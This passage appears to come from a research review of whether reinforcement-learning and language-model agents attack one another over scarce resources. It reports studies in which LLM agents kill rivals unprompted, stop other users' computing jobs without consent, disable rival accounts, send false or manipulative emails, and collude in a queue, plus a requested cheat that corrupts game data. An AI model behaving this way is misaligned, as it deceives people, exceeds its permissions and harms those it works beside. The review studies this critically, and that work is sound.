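Agents also attacked one another in *MAgent*, a much larger world built by a separate group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and University College London (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017). The platform can run up to a million agents on one graphics processor. In its gathering task, agents can eat food or kill others to monopolise it. After training, they rushed to the food first, but when two came close, they tried to kill each other.

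This resembles Gathering, but Zheng and colleagues presented it as a demonstration and did not count attacks or vary the amount of food. The agents also shared one network, with a learned code for each agent's identity, so the experiment is not a close test of independent learners. A later version, Farama's *Gather*, has 495 agents. An agent can kill another with one attack but must attack a piece of food five times to eat it, so a simple count of attacks would mix eating with fighting. In the documentation, Farama predicts that agents will leave one another alone until food becomes scarce, but does not report measuring this.

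A third group adapted the game Survivor from MAgent. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* reports that with 160 pieces of food, 227 of 230 agents survived to the end of the game. With 630 agents and the same amount of food, 490 survived, so the death rate rose from about 1 per cent to 22 per cent.

This process differs from the one in Gathering because all agents in Survivor used one policy, trained to maximise their summed reward. Killing could still raise that sum because of the bonus for group attacks. If two attackers each received a point and the dying agent lost one, the group's total rose by one, not counting any effect on food.

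*Neural MMO* is another independent environment, modelled on online role-playing games. In *Neural MMO* (2019), agents compete for limited food but have unlimited water. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) starts each agent with 10 units of food, water and health and removes one unit of food and one of water per step. An agent that finds nothing soon starts to lose health, and dies when none is left. Scarcity is therefore more serious than in Gathering, where an agent with no apples scores zero.

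According to *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021), an agent can also attack to take others' resources, not only to reduce competition, and fighting improves its combat skills. These added incentives make the game richer but attacks harder to interpret. A starving agent might attack to take another agent's food rather than to remove a rival for a shared supply. To isolate the effect of scarcity, an experimenter would need to vary the food supply while keeping the gains from loot and combat experience fixed.

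### How far the newer benchmarks go

The most repeatable of these findings is that an open commons collapses when the learners are self-interested. This happened in the original game, Wu's reconstruction, SocialJax and Melting Pot, with several learning algorithms. Agents also attack each other over limited food in independently built environments, but most of these experiments don't vary scarcity in a controlled way, which is what made Gathering informative. The finding that frequent tagging helps the commons recover is much less secure. Agents conserved the resource behind a guarded door in Melting Pot but not in SocialJax, so the result probably depends on details such as what a hit does and how agents learn.

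Newer work has concentrated on making agents perform better among unfamiliar ones. Agapiou and colleagues repeated each training run three times and found that group reward still worked best in *Open* and *Partnership*, although self-interested agents did better across the suite as a whole. However, a revised form of A3C moved from last place to first among the algorithms, probably because of an added technique for handling rewards of different sizes. That is a good reason not to attribute the 2021 differences between algorithms to fundamental differences in their social behaviour. Researchers have since tested newer algorithms on *Open*, including the one in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

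A contest based on Melting Pot scored entries against the 2.0 results, so a score above 1 meant an entry did better than the best earlier agent. *Beyond the high score* (2025) uses the contest results to estimate separate abilities related to cooperation, which is more informative than a single ranking. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes a Neural MMO competition that places 128 agents on new maps with new opponents, and the version in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a market where agents can buy and sell items. An entry can succeed there by foraging, trading or fighting, so we can't tell from its rank how often it attacked or whether it would have attacked less with plentiful food.

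## Does the fighting stop when agents have other motives or learn differently?

The fighting can stop, but some of the changes researchers have tried increase the harvest without ending the attacks, and one gives agents a new reason to attack. Most of the agents described so far earned reward only for their own apples and learned as if other agents were part of the environment. If aggression came from the game alone, changing the reward or the learning rule would have little effect on it.

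Most studies of these changes report only how much reward the agents collected. Reward can rise because agents fight more, as in the original commons game.

### Aversion to inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the reward so that agents lose points when their rewards differ from those of others. They took the formula from behavioural economics. If agent i is one of N agents and receives rᵢ from the game, its adjusted reward is

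Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over the other agents. The number α sets the penalty for being behind, and β the penalty for being ahead. Agents rarely collect apples at the same moment, so in the game itself they compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

Suppose agent A has 10 points and agent B has 4. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, A's adjusted reward is 10 − 0.05 × 6 = 9.7 and B's is 4 − 5 × 6 = −26. In their version of the harvesting game, firing the beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, and the target stays in the game. If B hits A, B has 3 points and A has −40, so B's adjusted reward rises to 3 − 0.05 × 43 = 0.85. That is a gain of almost 27 for B, whereas an agent that counted only its own points would lose 1 by firing.

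An agent averse to being behind therefore has a strong reason to shoot whoever is ahead, while one averse to being ahead gains less from taking more than its share and has no added reason to shoot anyone who is behind.

In groups of five, aversion to being ahead helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. Aversion to being behind helped much more, and one such agent was enough. That agent fined the ones that were overharvesting, and they learned to hold back. The fining beam removed nobody, so the improvement can't have come from having fewer agents on the map, as it probably did in the original commons game. The benefit depended on the penalty for being behind arriving while others were overharvesting.

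This increased the number of apples collected but did not end the aggression, and Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines. In another of their games, one agent could press a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's uncollected apples. Selfish agents had no reason to press the button and didn't, but agents averse to being behind pressed it even though they gained no apples.

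The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1 helps explain why inequity aversion is a risky remedy. A lone defector is 4 points ahead, so its payoff becomes 4 − 4β. Once β is above 0.25, this is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation, and the greed is gone. A lone cooperator is 4 points behind, so its payoff becomes −4α, and the fear grows. With α = 5, that payoff falls from 0 to −20. Because the fear remains, inequity aversion can at best turn this game into a Stag Hunt. At β = 0.05, defecting against a cooperator still yields 3.8, so the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma.

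Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that inequity aversion needed careful tuning and failed to produce cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma. They propose that agents exchange reward differences instead. In the simplest case, a lone defector that earned 4 reports this to its partner, which has been earning 0. The difference of 4 then moves from the defector to the cooperator, so the two swap payoffs. An agent now earns more by cooperating than by defecting, whether its partner cooperates (3 rather than 0) or defects (4 rather than 1). This remains true if every payoff is multiplied by ten. They prove that the exchange changes the incentives, but not that learners will settle on cooperation. They measure cooperation by total reward.

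### Caring about what others receive

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others with concern for equality. For two agents, the adjusted return is

u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equal returns. In the harvesting game, α was 0.3 and ρ was 0.6, so each agent put more weight on its partner's harvest than on its own. An agent values an equal split of 14 apples at 7. It values getting 10 while the other gets 4 at only about 5.6, so it would be worse off if it used a beam to get that result. It values getting 4 while the other gets 10 at about 8.

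Pairs of such agents collected 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for pairs trained on their average reward, 0.49 for selfish pairs and 0.43 for pairs averse to inequality. Altruism accounted for most of the improvement, and a preference for equality alone did not prevent overharvesting. The comparison apparently rests on one training run per method, and it tested only pairs, which are a much easier case than large groups.

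Wei and colleagues don't report how often agents fired in the harvesting game, but they describe beam use in Cleanup, a related game in which agents must clear waste from a river before apples will grow. All the agents, including the selfish ones, fired a lot at first, when they acted at random, but soon stopped. As in Hughes and colleagues' games, an agent loses a point for firing, and the target stays in play. A selfish agent gains little from firing, so it can learn to stop without caring about others. In the harvesting game, selfish pairs had poor harvests because they stripped the map of apples, and altruism helped by making agents eat more slowly.

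Concern for others can also increase firing. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed agents in a network and added the rewards of each agent's neighbours to its own. Unlike most researchers in this area, they counted shots. In one network of five agents, two had three neighbours each and the other three had two. By the end of training, the two best-connected agents had firing scores of about 20, compared with 5, 6 and 18 for the others. In most of the networks, the best-connected agents also collected the least.

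Gao and Ventresca interpret these shots as costly punishment that protects the neighbours' apples from overharvesting. They infer this from how often agents fired and what everyone earned, but counting whom each agent hit would test it more directly. In a star-shaped network, where the central agent cares about all four outer agents and they care only about the central one, the central agent learned to punish in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired indiscriminately, and the group did worse than in any other network. A high rate of beam use is therefore not enough to tell whether a policy is selfish or protective.

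### Learning that takes other learners into account

Independent learners ignore how their behaviour affects what others learn. Opponent shaping is meant to correct this. The first well-known method, LOLA, appeared in 2018 and estimates how an agent's behaviour will change its opponent's next learning update. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists its drawbacks: the agent must know the opponent's learning rule, the calculation is noisy, and it covers only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

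*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* offers a simpler rule. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Ordinary methods of this kind make actions with a positive advantage more likely. The new rule replaces the agent's own advantage A¹ at step t with

A* = A¹ₜ + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × A²ₜ,

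where A² is the other agent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the weight of the added term. With more than two agents, A² becomes the sum over all the others.

Suppose that leaving an apple has an advantage of −1 for an agent and 3 for its neighbour, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99. If the agent's past advantages sum to 2, then A* = −1 + 0.99 × 2 × 3 = 4.94, and the agent learns to leave the apple. If they sum to −2, A* is −6.94, and the agent learns to take the apple. An agent therefore learns to help a neighbour if it has been doing well alongside them, and to harm them if it has been doing badly. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the learned behaviour resembled tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

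The harder test was the open version of *Commons Harvest* in Melting Pot, where five copies of the trained agent played with two unfamiliar agents that overharvest. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline agent trained to exploit others scores 1, the best Advantage Alignment agent averaged 1.63, and no other algorithm averaged more than 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so it shows what the method can achieve rather than its typical performance.

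What these agents did depended on β:

| Weight on the added term (β) | Behaviour of the best agent |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ate apples as fast as possible |
| 1 | Guarded a bush, shot agents that approached it, and ate with moderate restraint |
| 2 | Moved around the bushes and left some apples on each |

The agent that scored 1.63 guarded its bush by shooting. The restrained agents had the highest "pro-social" return but did less well in the test with strangers. So the most successful agents still attacked. They had learned to hold territory, much like the armed agent in the original commons game, although this map has no doors to defend. The map, apples and beam were the same for all three values of β, so the game alone doesn't determine whether agents attack.

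The method may steer agents away from a bad equilibrium while they are still learning, but it won't pull them out of one they have reached. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* includes a proof that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, because every action agents take there has an advantage of zero. In the original commons game, the equilibrium among the tested policies was for all twelve agents to tag.

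Later work mostly addresses other questions. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment to investment. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) changes the learning update to make returns fairer. With this change, all four agents in a harvesting game ended up with similar returns, even though two started closer to the apples. The agents could have reached similar returns with or without shooting, so the result is evidence about equality but not about aggression.

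### Reputation and gossip

Wu found that agents with a reputation system collected more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 for the baseline agents described earlier. They also spent less time tagged out of the game, which was Wu's measure of fighting.

Each agent uses fixed rules to form an opinion of the others it can see. These opinions, averaged over the group and over time, give each agent a reputation between −1 and 1. An agent's opinion of another falls if the other eats one of the last two apples in view, stands where there are no apples left, or fires at an agent with a good reputation. It rises if the other is next to one of the last two apples and leaves it alone. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation has no effect.

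The system then adds that reputation to the agent's reward at every step, so a perfect reputation is worth as much as eating an apple each step. By comparison, an agent that collects 110 apples in an episode gets one only about every nine steps. Because the system imposes what could be a very large penalty for unprovoked attacks, as well as providing information, it is not surprising that the agents became more peaceful.

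Gossip itself made a smaller difference. Wu compared agents that kept their opinions private, shared them with those nearby, or shared them with everyone. All three groups did far better than the baseline, even the private one, where the group's average opinion still affected each agent's rewards. Wider sharing made the harvest larger and more sustainable, and directed more of the hits at agents with bad reputations. But agents that shared with everyone were slightly less peaceful and less equal than the other two groups. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation among all the others gets hit repeatedly and has little chance to recover its standing.

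The experiment lacks a useful comparison with agents that lose points for firing but have no reputations. It also assumes that agents report their opinions truthfully. If they could lie, an agent might damage a rival's reputation and leave the shooting to others.

### Binding contracts

People often solve such problems by agreement. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract that transfers reward between agents according to their actions. The contract takes effect only if all the agents accept it. They can still choose any action, but the transfers are automatic, so no agent can break the contract.

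The payoffs invented earlier for Gathering show how this could work for tagging. Suppose a contract makes any agent that tags give the other 35 of its reward, so the transfers cancel if both tag. A lone tagger then gets 80 − 35 = 45, less than the 50 it would get by staying peaceful. Its rival gets 15 + 35 = 50, more than the 40 it would get by fighting back. The contract removes both greed and fear as reasons to tag, and each agent should accept it, since each would get 50 with it and 40 without it.

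Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that agents can observe the whole game, one agent proposes the contract and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. Under these conditions, every equilibrium in which agents would act rationally at every point the game could reach maximizes the group's total reward. The proposer can keep the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than without a contract. The guarantee fails if several agents can make proposals.

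A group can earn its highest total reward while some agents still fight. Among the policies tested in the original commons game, the group did best with five taggers and seven non-taggers. If those were the only policies available, the best contract would reward seven agents for not tagging and let the other five continue.

Christoffersen and colleagues removed the tagging beam from their harvesting game, so their experiments don't show how contracts would affect tagging. Their contract charged an agent for taking an apple with few other apples nearby and divided the payment among the other agents. With four or eight agents, it produced a higher total reward than selfish training. With two, selfish training did best, since the map was large enough for the agents to stay out of each other's way. The researchers wrote the terms, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. In *CoopEval*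 (2026), language models draft the contracts themselves and vote on them.

### Programs written by language models

Agents can follow a policy written by a language model instead of learning one by trial and error. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a language model wrote a short program for playing Gathering, ten agents all ran it, and the model revised it three times after receiving the results. In one condition, the feedback was only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also included the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both conditions, the model was instructed to maximise reward per agent.

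Agents running the program inspected from the extra-feedback condition never fire. The program gives each agent the squares it can reach before the others and updates these territories as the agents move. The program inspected from the reward-only condition divides the map into fixed strips, but it also includes ranked attack rules. An agent running it shoots if the next hit would remove a rival, turns to line up such a shot, chases rivals that have already been hit, and fires at any that come very close.

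There is only weak evidence that information about the group made the model peaceful. The comparison of attack rules covers only one program from each condition. The experimenter calculated the peace score for every run, but it is not in the published table of results. The harvests were also almost the same. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two models, agents collected 4.58 apples per step in the reward-only condition and 4.59 with the extra feedback. About 120 squares that each refill after 25 steps can supply roughly 4.8 apples per step, so both sets of programs were near the limit, and any fighting reduced the harvest very little.

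The setup also removes most of the usual reason to attack. Every agent runs the same program and the score is their average, so whatever one agent gains by tagging another is offset by the other's loss. The attack rules in the reward-only program therefore wasted time. Perhaps the model wrote them because its instructions described the beam and supplied functions for aiming it.

A separate test in the Cleanup game counted only one agent's reward. The experimenter asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find ways of cheating, and it wrote five programs that altered the game's internal data. One made its rivals' time-outs last forever, which raised its own agent's reward from 17 to 103 when the rivals ran a simple apple-collecting program. Because the model was asked to cheat, the result isn't evidence that it would do so unprompted. It shows how much an agent can gain by disabling rivals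 when their losses don't count against its score.

### Would anyone choose these remedies?

A sceptic can reply that this work shows only that aggression can be avoided, not that it is unlikely. The designers knew what they wanted to improve and chose rewards, rules and contracts to improve it. Wu's system directly penalises unprovoked attacks. Hughes and colleagues and Wei and colleagues searched for the settings that worked best. An agent whose designer had a different goal would have none of these measures.

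The reply is correct, but it applies equally to the experiments that found aggression. Leibo and colleagues chose a beam with no penalty for firing, and learners with no memory of who had shot them. We can't learn from either kind of study how common aggression would be among agents that people build for other purposes. The selfish agents in Cleanup that stopped firing a beam that carried a penalty are more informative, since nobody had changed their motives to make them peaceful.

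Someone who deploys an agent for their own benefit also has little reason to make it value a competitor's harvest above its own. Such agents may be easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues say this of their agents that are averse to being ahead. Melting Pot agents trained on group reward lost most of their harvest when two strangers joined them on open ground. Advantage Alignment is the easiest of these methods to justify to a self-interested owner because it did well against exploiters, but its best-scoring agent shot at any agent that came near its bush.

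## Do agents built on language models fight over scarce resources?

Some do, but how often they attack differs greatly between models and may change with a single sentence in the prompt, the text that describes a model's situation and options. Agents in Gathering learned over millions of steps that firing led to more apples. Most language models, by contrast, are trained before the game, mainly on text. They read a description of the rules and respond with an action, and nothing that happens in the game alters the network. An attack on the first move must therefore come from the earlier training and the prompt. Later moves can depend on experience, but only through what the model can still read, such as a record of recent events or its own notes.

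Scarcity therefore also affects language models differently from the learners in Gathering, for whom it changed how much reward followed a shot. Scarcity reaches a language model mostly as information, such as a low energy reading, and its effect depends on what the model's training has associated with that kind of situation.

### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a version of Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of simple agents gathering food. Each agent lives on a 30-by-30 grid and uses 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stand still. A piece of food provides 50 units, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can give each other energy, or kill another agent in view and take its energy. The prompt describes these rules but sets no goal, not even survival.

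In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps. Killing the other immediately would roughly double that, but the killer would still starve. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent, and the other five models never did. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent.

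Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but it was almost certainly six for each model and prompt. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the other statistics are also consistent with six trials. With the game sentence, for example, GPT-4o shared energy an average of 0.5 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 1.22, which is what you get if it shared three times in one trial and never in the other five. The table gives the percentages as counts out of six. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which an agent had orders in its prompt to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison.

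| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Six trials are enough to show that some models will sometimes kill another agent without being told to. GPT-4o's five attacks in six trials, compared with none in 30 trials of the five peaceful models, are also unlikely to be due to chance. Finer comparisons are unreliable. A model that attacks in a third of such trials has about a 9 per cent chance of not attacking in any of six. GPT-4o's true attack rate could be anywhere from about 36 per cent to nearly 100. If the game sentence had no effect, a difference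 as large as five attacks against one, in either direction, would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

The test also doesn't show how much the lack of food mattered, because there is no matching two-agent trial with food. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked in a larger simulation with food and up to 60 agents, so starvation wasn't necessary for attacks.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models absorbed a survival instinct from human writing. The results of the poison test fit this conclusion poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but walked into the poison every time, while GPT-4o-mini never attacked and refused the poison in four of six trials. A direct order might override the instinct in some models, but then the instinct would be of little use for predicting what a model does. Masumori and Ikegami also write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1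 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Pro.

### Newer tests that vary scarcity

All eight of those models date from 2024 or 2025. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test of scarcity. Five agents share a fishery, which they can govern by penalising large catches, moving resources between members, or removing a member from the group. The fishery can support all five comfortably in one condition and only just in another. In a third, fishing alone can't keep all five alive.

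The agents sacrificed other members and sometimes themselves. How readily they did so depended on scarcity and, as in the Sugarscape study, on one sentence of framing. They were much less inclined to exile anyone if the group already had stored resources. When fish were abundant, self-government made the whole group's survival 22.5 percentage points more likely, but this advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed everyone.

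Exile has a clearer purpose here than killing did in the two-agent trial, because removing one member leaves more fish for the other four, much as time-outs relieved the pressure on apples in the commons-harvest game. The group also decides on exile together, so "fighting" may be the wrong word for it. Most studies of this kind don't let agents exile one another. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found that groups with elected leaders kept a shared resource going for 128.6 per cent longer, but the agents could only propose policies, vote, talk and choose how much to harvest.

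Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself use up energy. Each of five small open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, pays for the text it generates according to

C = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost a 4-billion model 30 units and a 9-billion model 45. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and those that answer the same question correctly split the reward. An agent with no energy left shuts down unless another donates some. In the competitive version the prompt tells each agent to maximise its own energy, and in the cooperative version the group's total.

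Hansen and colleagues created scarcity by halving the number of questions per round from twelve to six. In the competitive version, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds, as before. One of the two larger models lasted 9.2 rounds on average, down from 14.0, and the other lasted 7.2, up from 5.2. These differences may be noise, since there were only five runs and the results varied widely between them. Agents picked the same question more often, 17.2 times per run compared with 12.8. In the cooperative version, two of the small models earned more per unit of energy spent, perhaps because a shorter list took less thought.

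A separate experiment let agents spend 10 units to sabotage a question so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only one model, Qwen3-8B, did this, four times and only in the competitive version. This is a weak test of whether such models avoid conflict, because an agent told to maximise its own energy has no reason to choose an action that hurts rivals but brings it no energy. Hansen and colleagues also changed one thing at a time, so sabotage was available only when there were twelve questions. The runs therefore don't show whether scarcity would have made it more common.

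Competition appeared more subtly in the advice agents gave one another before each round. In the competitive version, agents more often recommended the same question to several others while leaving themselves out. Agents who followed this advice would have had to share a reward.

### Crowding and false claims

Agents can compete harmfully even when they can't attack each other. In Johnson's study of limited capacity, described earlier, the agents were seven small models with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model predicted how many agents would try to use the resource next, and a surrounding program used the forecast to set the agent's chance of trying. The models never changed. In the adaptive versions, experience adjusted one number per agent, which set how far it followed or opposed its model's forecast.

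Whether this adaptation helped depended on how many places there were per agent. When there was less than about half a place per agent, a group of simple agents choosing at random overloaded the resource least, but above that threshold, groups of varied, adaptive agents did better. For example, seven cars sharing two charging points would be below the threshold, while seven sharing five would be above it.

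Johnson also reports that, when there was only one place, the most successful type of agent won 84.2 per cent of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of all rounds. The scoring rule suggests that these agents won mostly by holding back rather than by seizing the resource, because the agents that stay away win an overloaded round. Only 8.5 per cent of rounds weren't overloaded, so at least about nine tenths of the wins must have come from staying away.

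Crowding can leave capacity unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents running the same model chose between two options, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. In all 24 runs of one condition, every agent chose the larger option, so the group completed six jobs when it could have completed eight. Agents that share a model and receive the same information tend to make the same choice, which can explain the unused capacity without any rivalry.

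Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, looked for deception instead of attacks. They analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulations, each covering a year, in which language models ran competing vending-machine businesses. The instructions told agents to run their business profitably and neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Another language model judged 12.6 per cent of the emails to be misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. About two thirds of these were false claims.

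Emails from agents with low stock were more likely to be misaligned, but the size of the effect depends on which model judged the emails. With labels from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first judge, the odds were 1.58 times as high, which would raise a rate of 12 per cent to about 18 per cent. The odds ratio was 1.36 with labels from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.31 with labels from GPT-5.6 Terra, and neither result rules out the possibility of no effect. The ratio fell to 1.10 when only emails flagged by all three judges counted as misaligned, but the effect held under a majority vote. Falling revenue, another kind of pressure, showed no detectable association with misaligned emails.

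Even if the association is real, the agents may not be trying to cheat anyone. Li and colleagues had reasoning summaries for 218 of the flagged emails, and only 33 confirmed a misaligned intention. Under the first judge, none of the 131 false claims with a summary did. A shopkeeper short of stock might lie to get supplies, but it might also be juggling more orders and make more mistakes. Li and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. They found firmer evidence of retaliation, since a recent misaligned email from the same business multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65.

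### An orchard and a computing budget

*OpenSocialJax* is the 2026 game closest to the original experiments. Guo and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in teams of five that harvest apples. As in the commons-harvest game, a patch eaten bare never recovers. An agent can also fire a beam that sends its target back to a starting place and freezes it for 12 steps, with no gain or loss of points. On each of three maps, each team played five trials and kept notes between them.

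Every team ate all the apples before the end of every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive longest, partly by waiting for apples to regrow, and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. Its restraint weakened from the third trial on, by which time most of its agents had noted that others would strip the patches anyway. When a single Claude agent played with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow and earned no more than they did.

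Guo and colleagues concentrate on harvests rather than how often agents fired, but their examples include some shooting. In one trial, a GPT-6-Sol agent had set out to shoot another agent by step 10, when the nearest patch still had plenty of apples, and two rivals had hit that GPT-6-Sol agent three times by step 40. One Claude agent noted that shooting the agent stripping the patches "once or twice did not stop it". These examples show that current models use the beam, but not that they use it more when apples are scarce.

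*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave agents tasks more like office work. In one of its four environments, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent, and the agents share an overnight computing budget that is too small for everyone's jobs. In one case, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget covers only 100 million. The agents can send messages, start jobs, and stop or shrink one another's jobs.

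GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra and Qwen3.8-max did this to other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59, and Claude Opus 5 never did it. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

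Stopping a rival's job resembles tagging because it frees a scarce resource, but it may not be selfish. Episodes with such interference usually produced more valuable work overall than episodes of the same scenario without it. An agent that stops a trivial job so that an urgent one can finish is acting as a sensible manager would, but without permission. The published rates combine such cases with those in which an agent clears space for its own user. They are also averages over 25 scenarios, so they don't show whether interference increased as the budget got tighter.

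Interference was not the main reason these teams did badly. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents never interfered, yet they achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the users achieved 64 per cent. In larger teams, most agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

Some apparent aggression also came from agents not reading their messages. In another environment, agents arranged a shared food order or booking, and one user had a special request. For each of four models, an agent made a change that went against the request in at least 65 per cent of team episodes. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had seen it only about half to two thirds of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and made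 agents read their messages before ordering, about 73 per cent of the Opus 5 episodes and 62 per cent of the Sonnet 5 episodes succeeded.

Agents can also use the rules to exclude others. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for cheap computing time in a queue where they could pay a fee for priority. Pairs of agents sometimes moved each other forward and delayed the rest. Warnings against unfair behaviour often failed to stop such strategies when the rules still rewarded them.

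Incompatible instructions can also cause conflict, even when resources aren't scarce. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with interacting agents, and *When AI Agents Clash* reports one of them in more detail. Three Claude agents worked on the same software project with incompatible instructions, and none knew about the others. They treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began disabling rival accounts. They had enough resources, but the project could not be in three different states at once.

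### Do the models respond to payoffs or to the story?

A sceptic can say that the language model is just continuing the story its prompt begins, not really competing for resources. A prompt that mentions starvation, killing and a neighbour with energy to steal resembles the opening of a grim survival story, and an attack is a plausible next line.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) make a version of this argument in *Same Method, Different Task*, pointing out that a model trained to predict text has never had anything at stake in the events it describes. They tested 540 agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro, in groups of four. The prompt described a shared stock that could run out. In one condition, each agent also had a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 units in each of eight periods, and was removed if its reserve reached zero. To last all eight periods, an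 agent had to take an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per period from the stock.

The shared stock could not run out. The program granted every request in full, and nothing one agent took affected the others. Yet 22 to 32 per cent of the agents with reserves, depending on the model, went bankrupt because they took too little. When the researchers later asked all 540 agents how much they would take in various situations, none chose the maximum every time. The agents seem to have responded to the dilemma described in the prompt, although the program did not contain one.

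This is less damaging than it first appears, because the agents had no good way of knowing that the danger was imaginary. Holding back is a reasonable response to being told that overuse will ruin everyone. Going bankrupt is harder to excuse, since the agents could watch their own reserves shrink. Downes and colleagues call the result suggestive and not a test, because the environment contained no real dilemma.

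Their data also contain evidence that consequences affect how much agents take. When asked what they would take if others took little, Llama agents with reserves answered about 18 units, close to what they needed to stay solvent, while those without reserves answered 30 or more. Claude agents whose takings had no consequences took 17.7 units more in the last period than in the middle of the game, while those with reserves took only 6.0 more. However, the models may simply have been responding to the extra arithmetic in the prompt.

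The game sentence in the Sugarscape study is the clearest evidence against explaining attacks by payoffs alone, because it changed how the situation was described without changing what an agent could gain by attacking. However, this result rests on a dozen trials of GPT-4o. The fishery study found that a single sentence had a similar effect. Payoffs also poorly explain the pointless attack rules that a language model wrote for Gathering.

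The notes in *OpenSocialJax* are the best evidence on the other side, that experience in the game can change what agents do. Claude's agents, which carried their notes forward between trials, began by sparing apples but saw others eat them. Over several trials they stopped sparing them, although the prompt and rules stayed the same. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for attacks. A simple test would keep the wording of the Sugarscape prompt but let some agents discover, over repeated trials, that killing yields no energy. If they kept killing at the same rate, the story would explain most of the killing.

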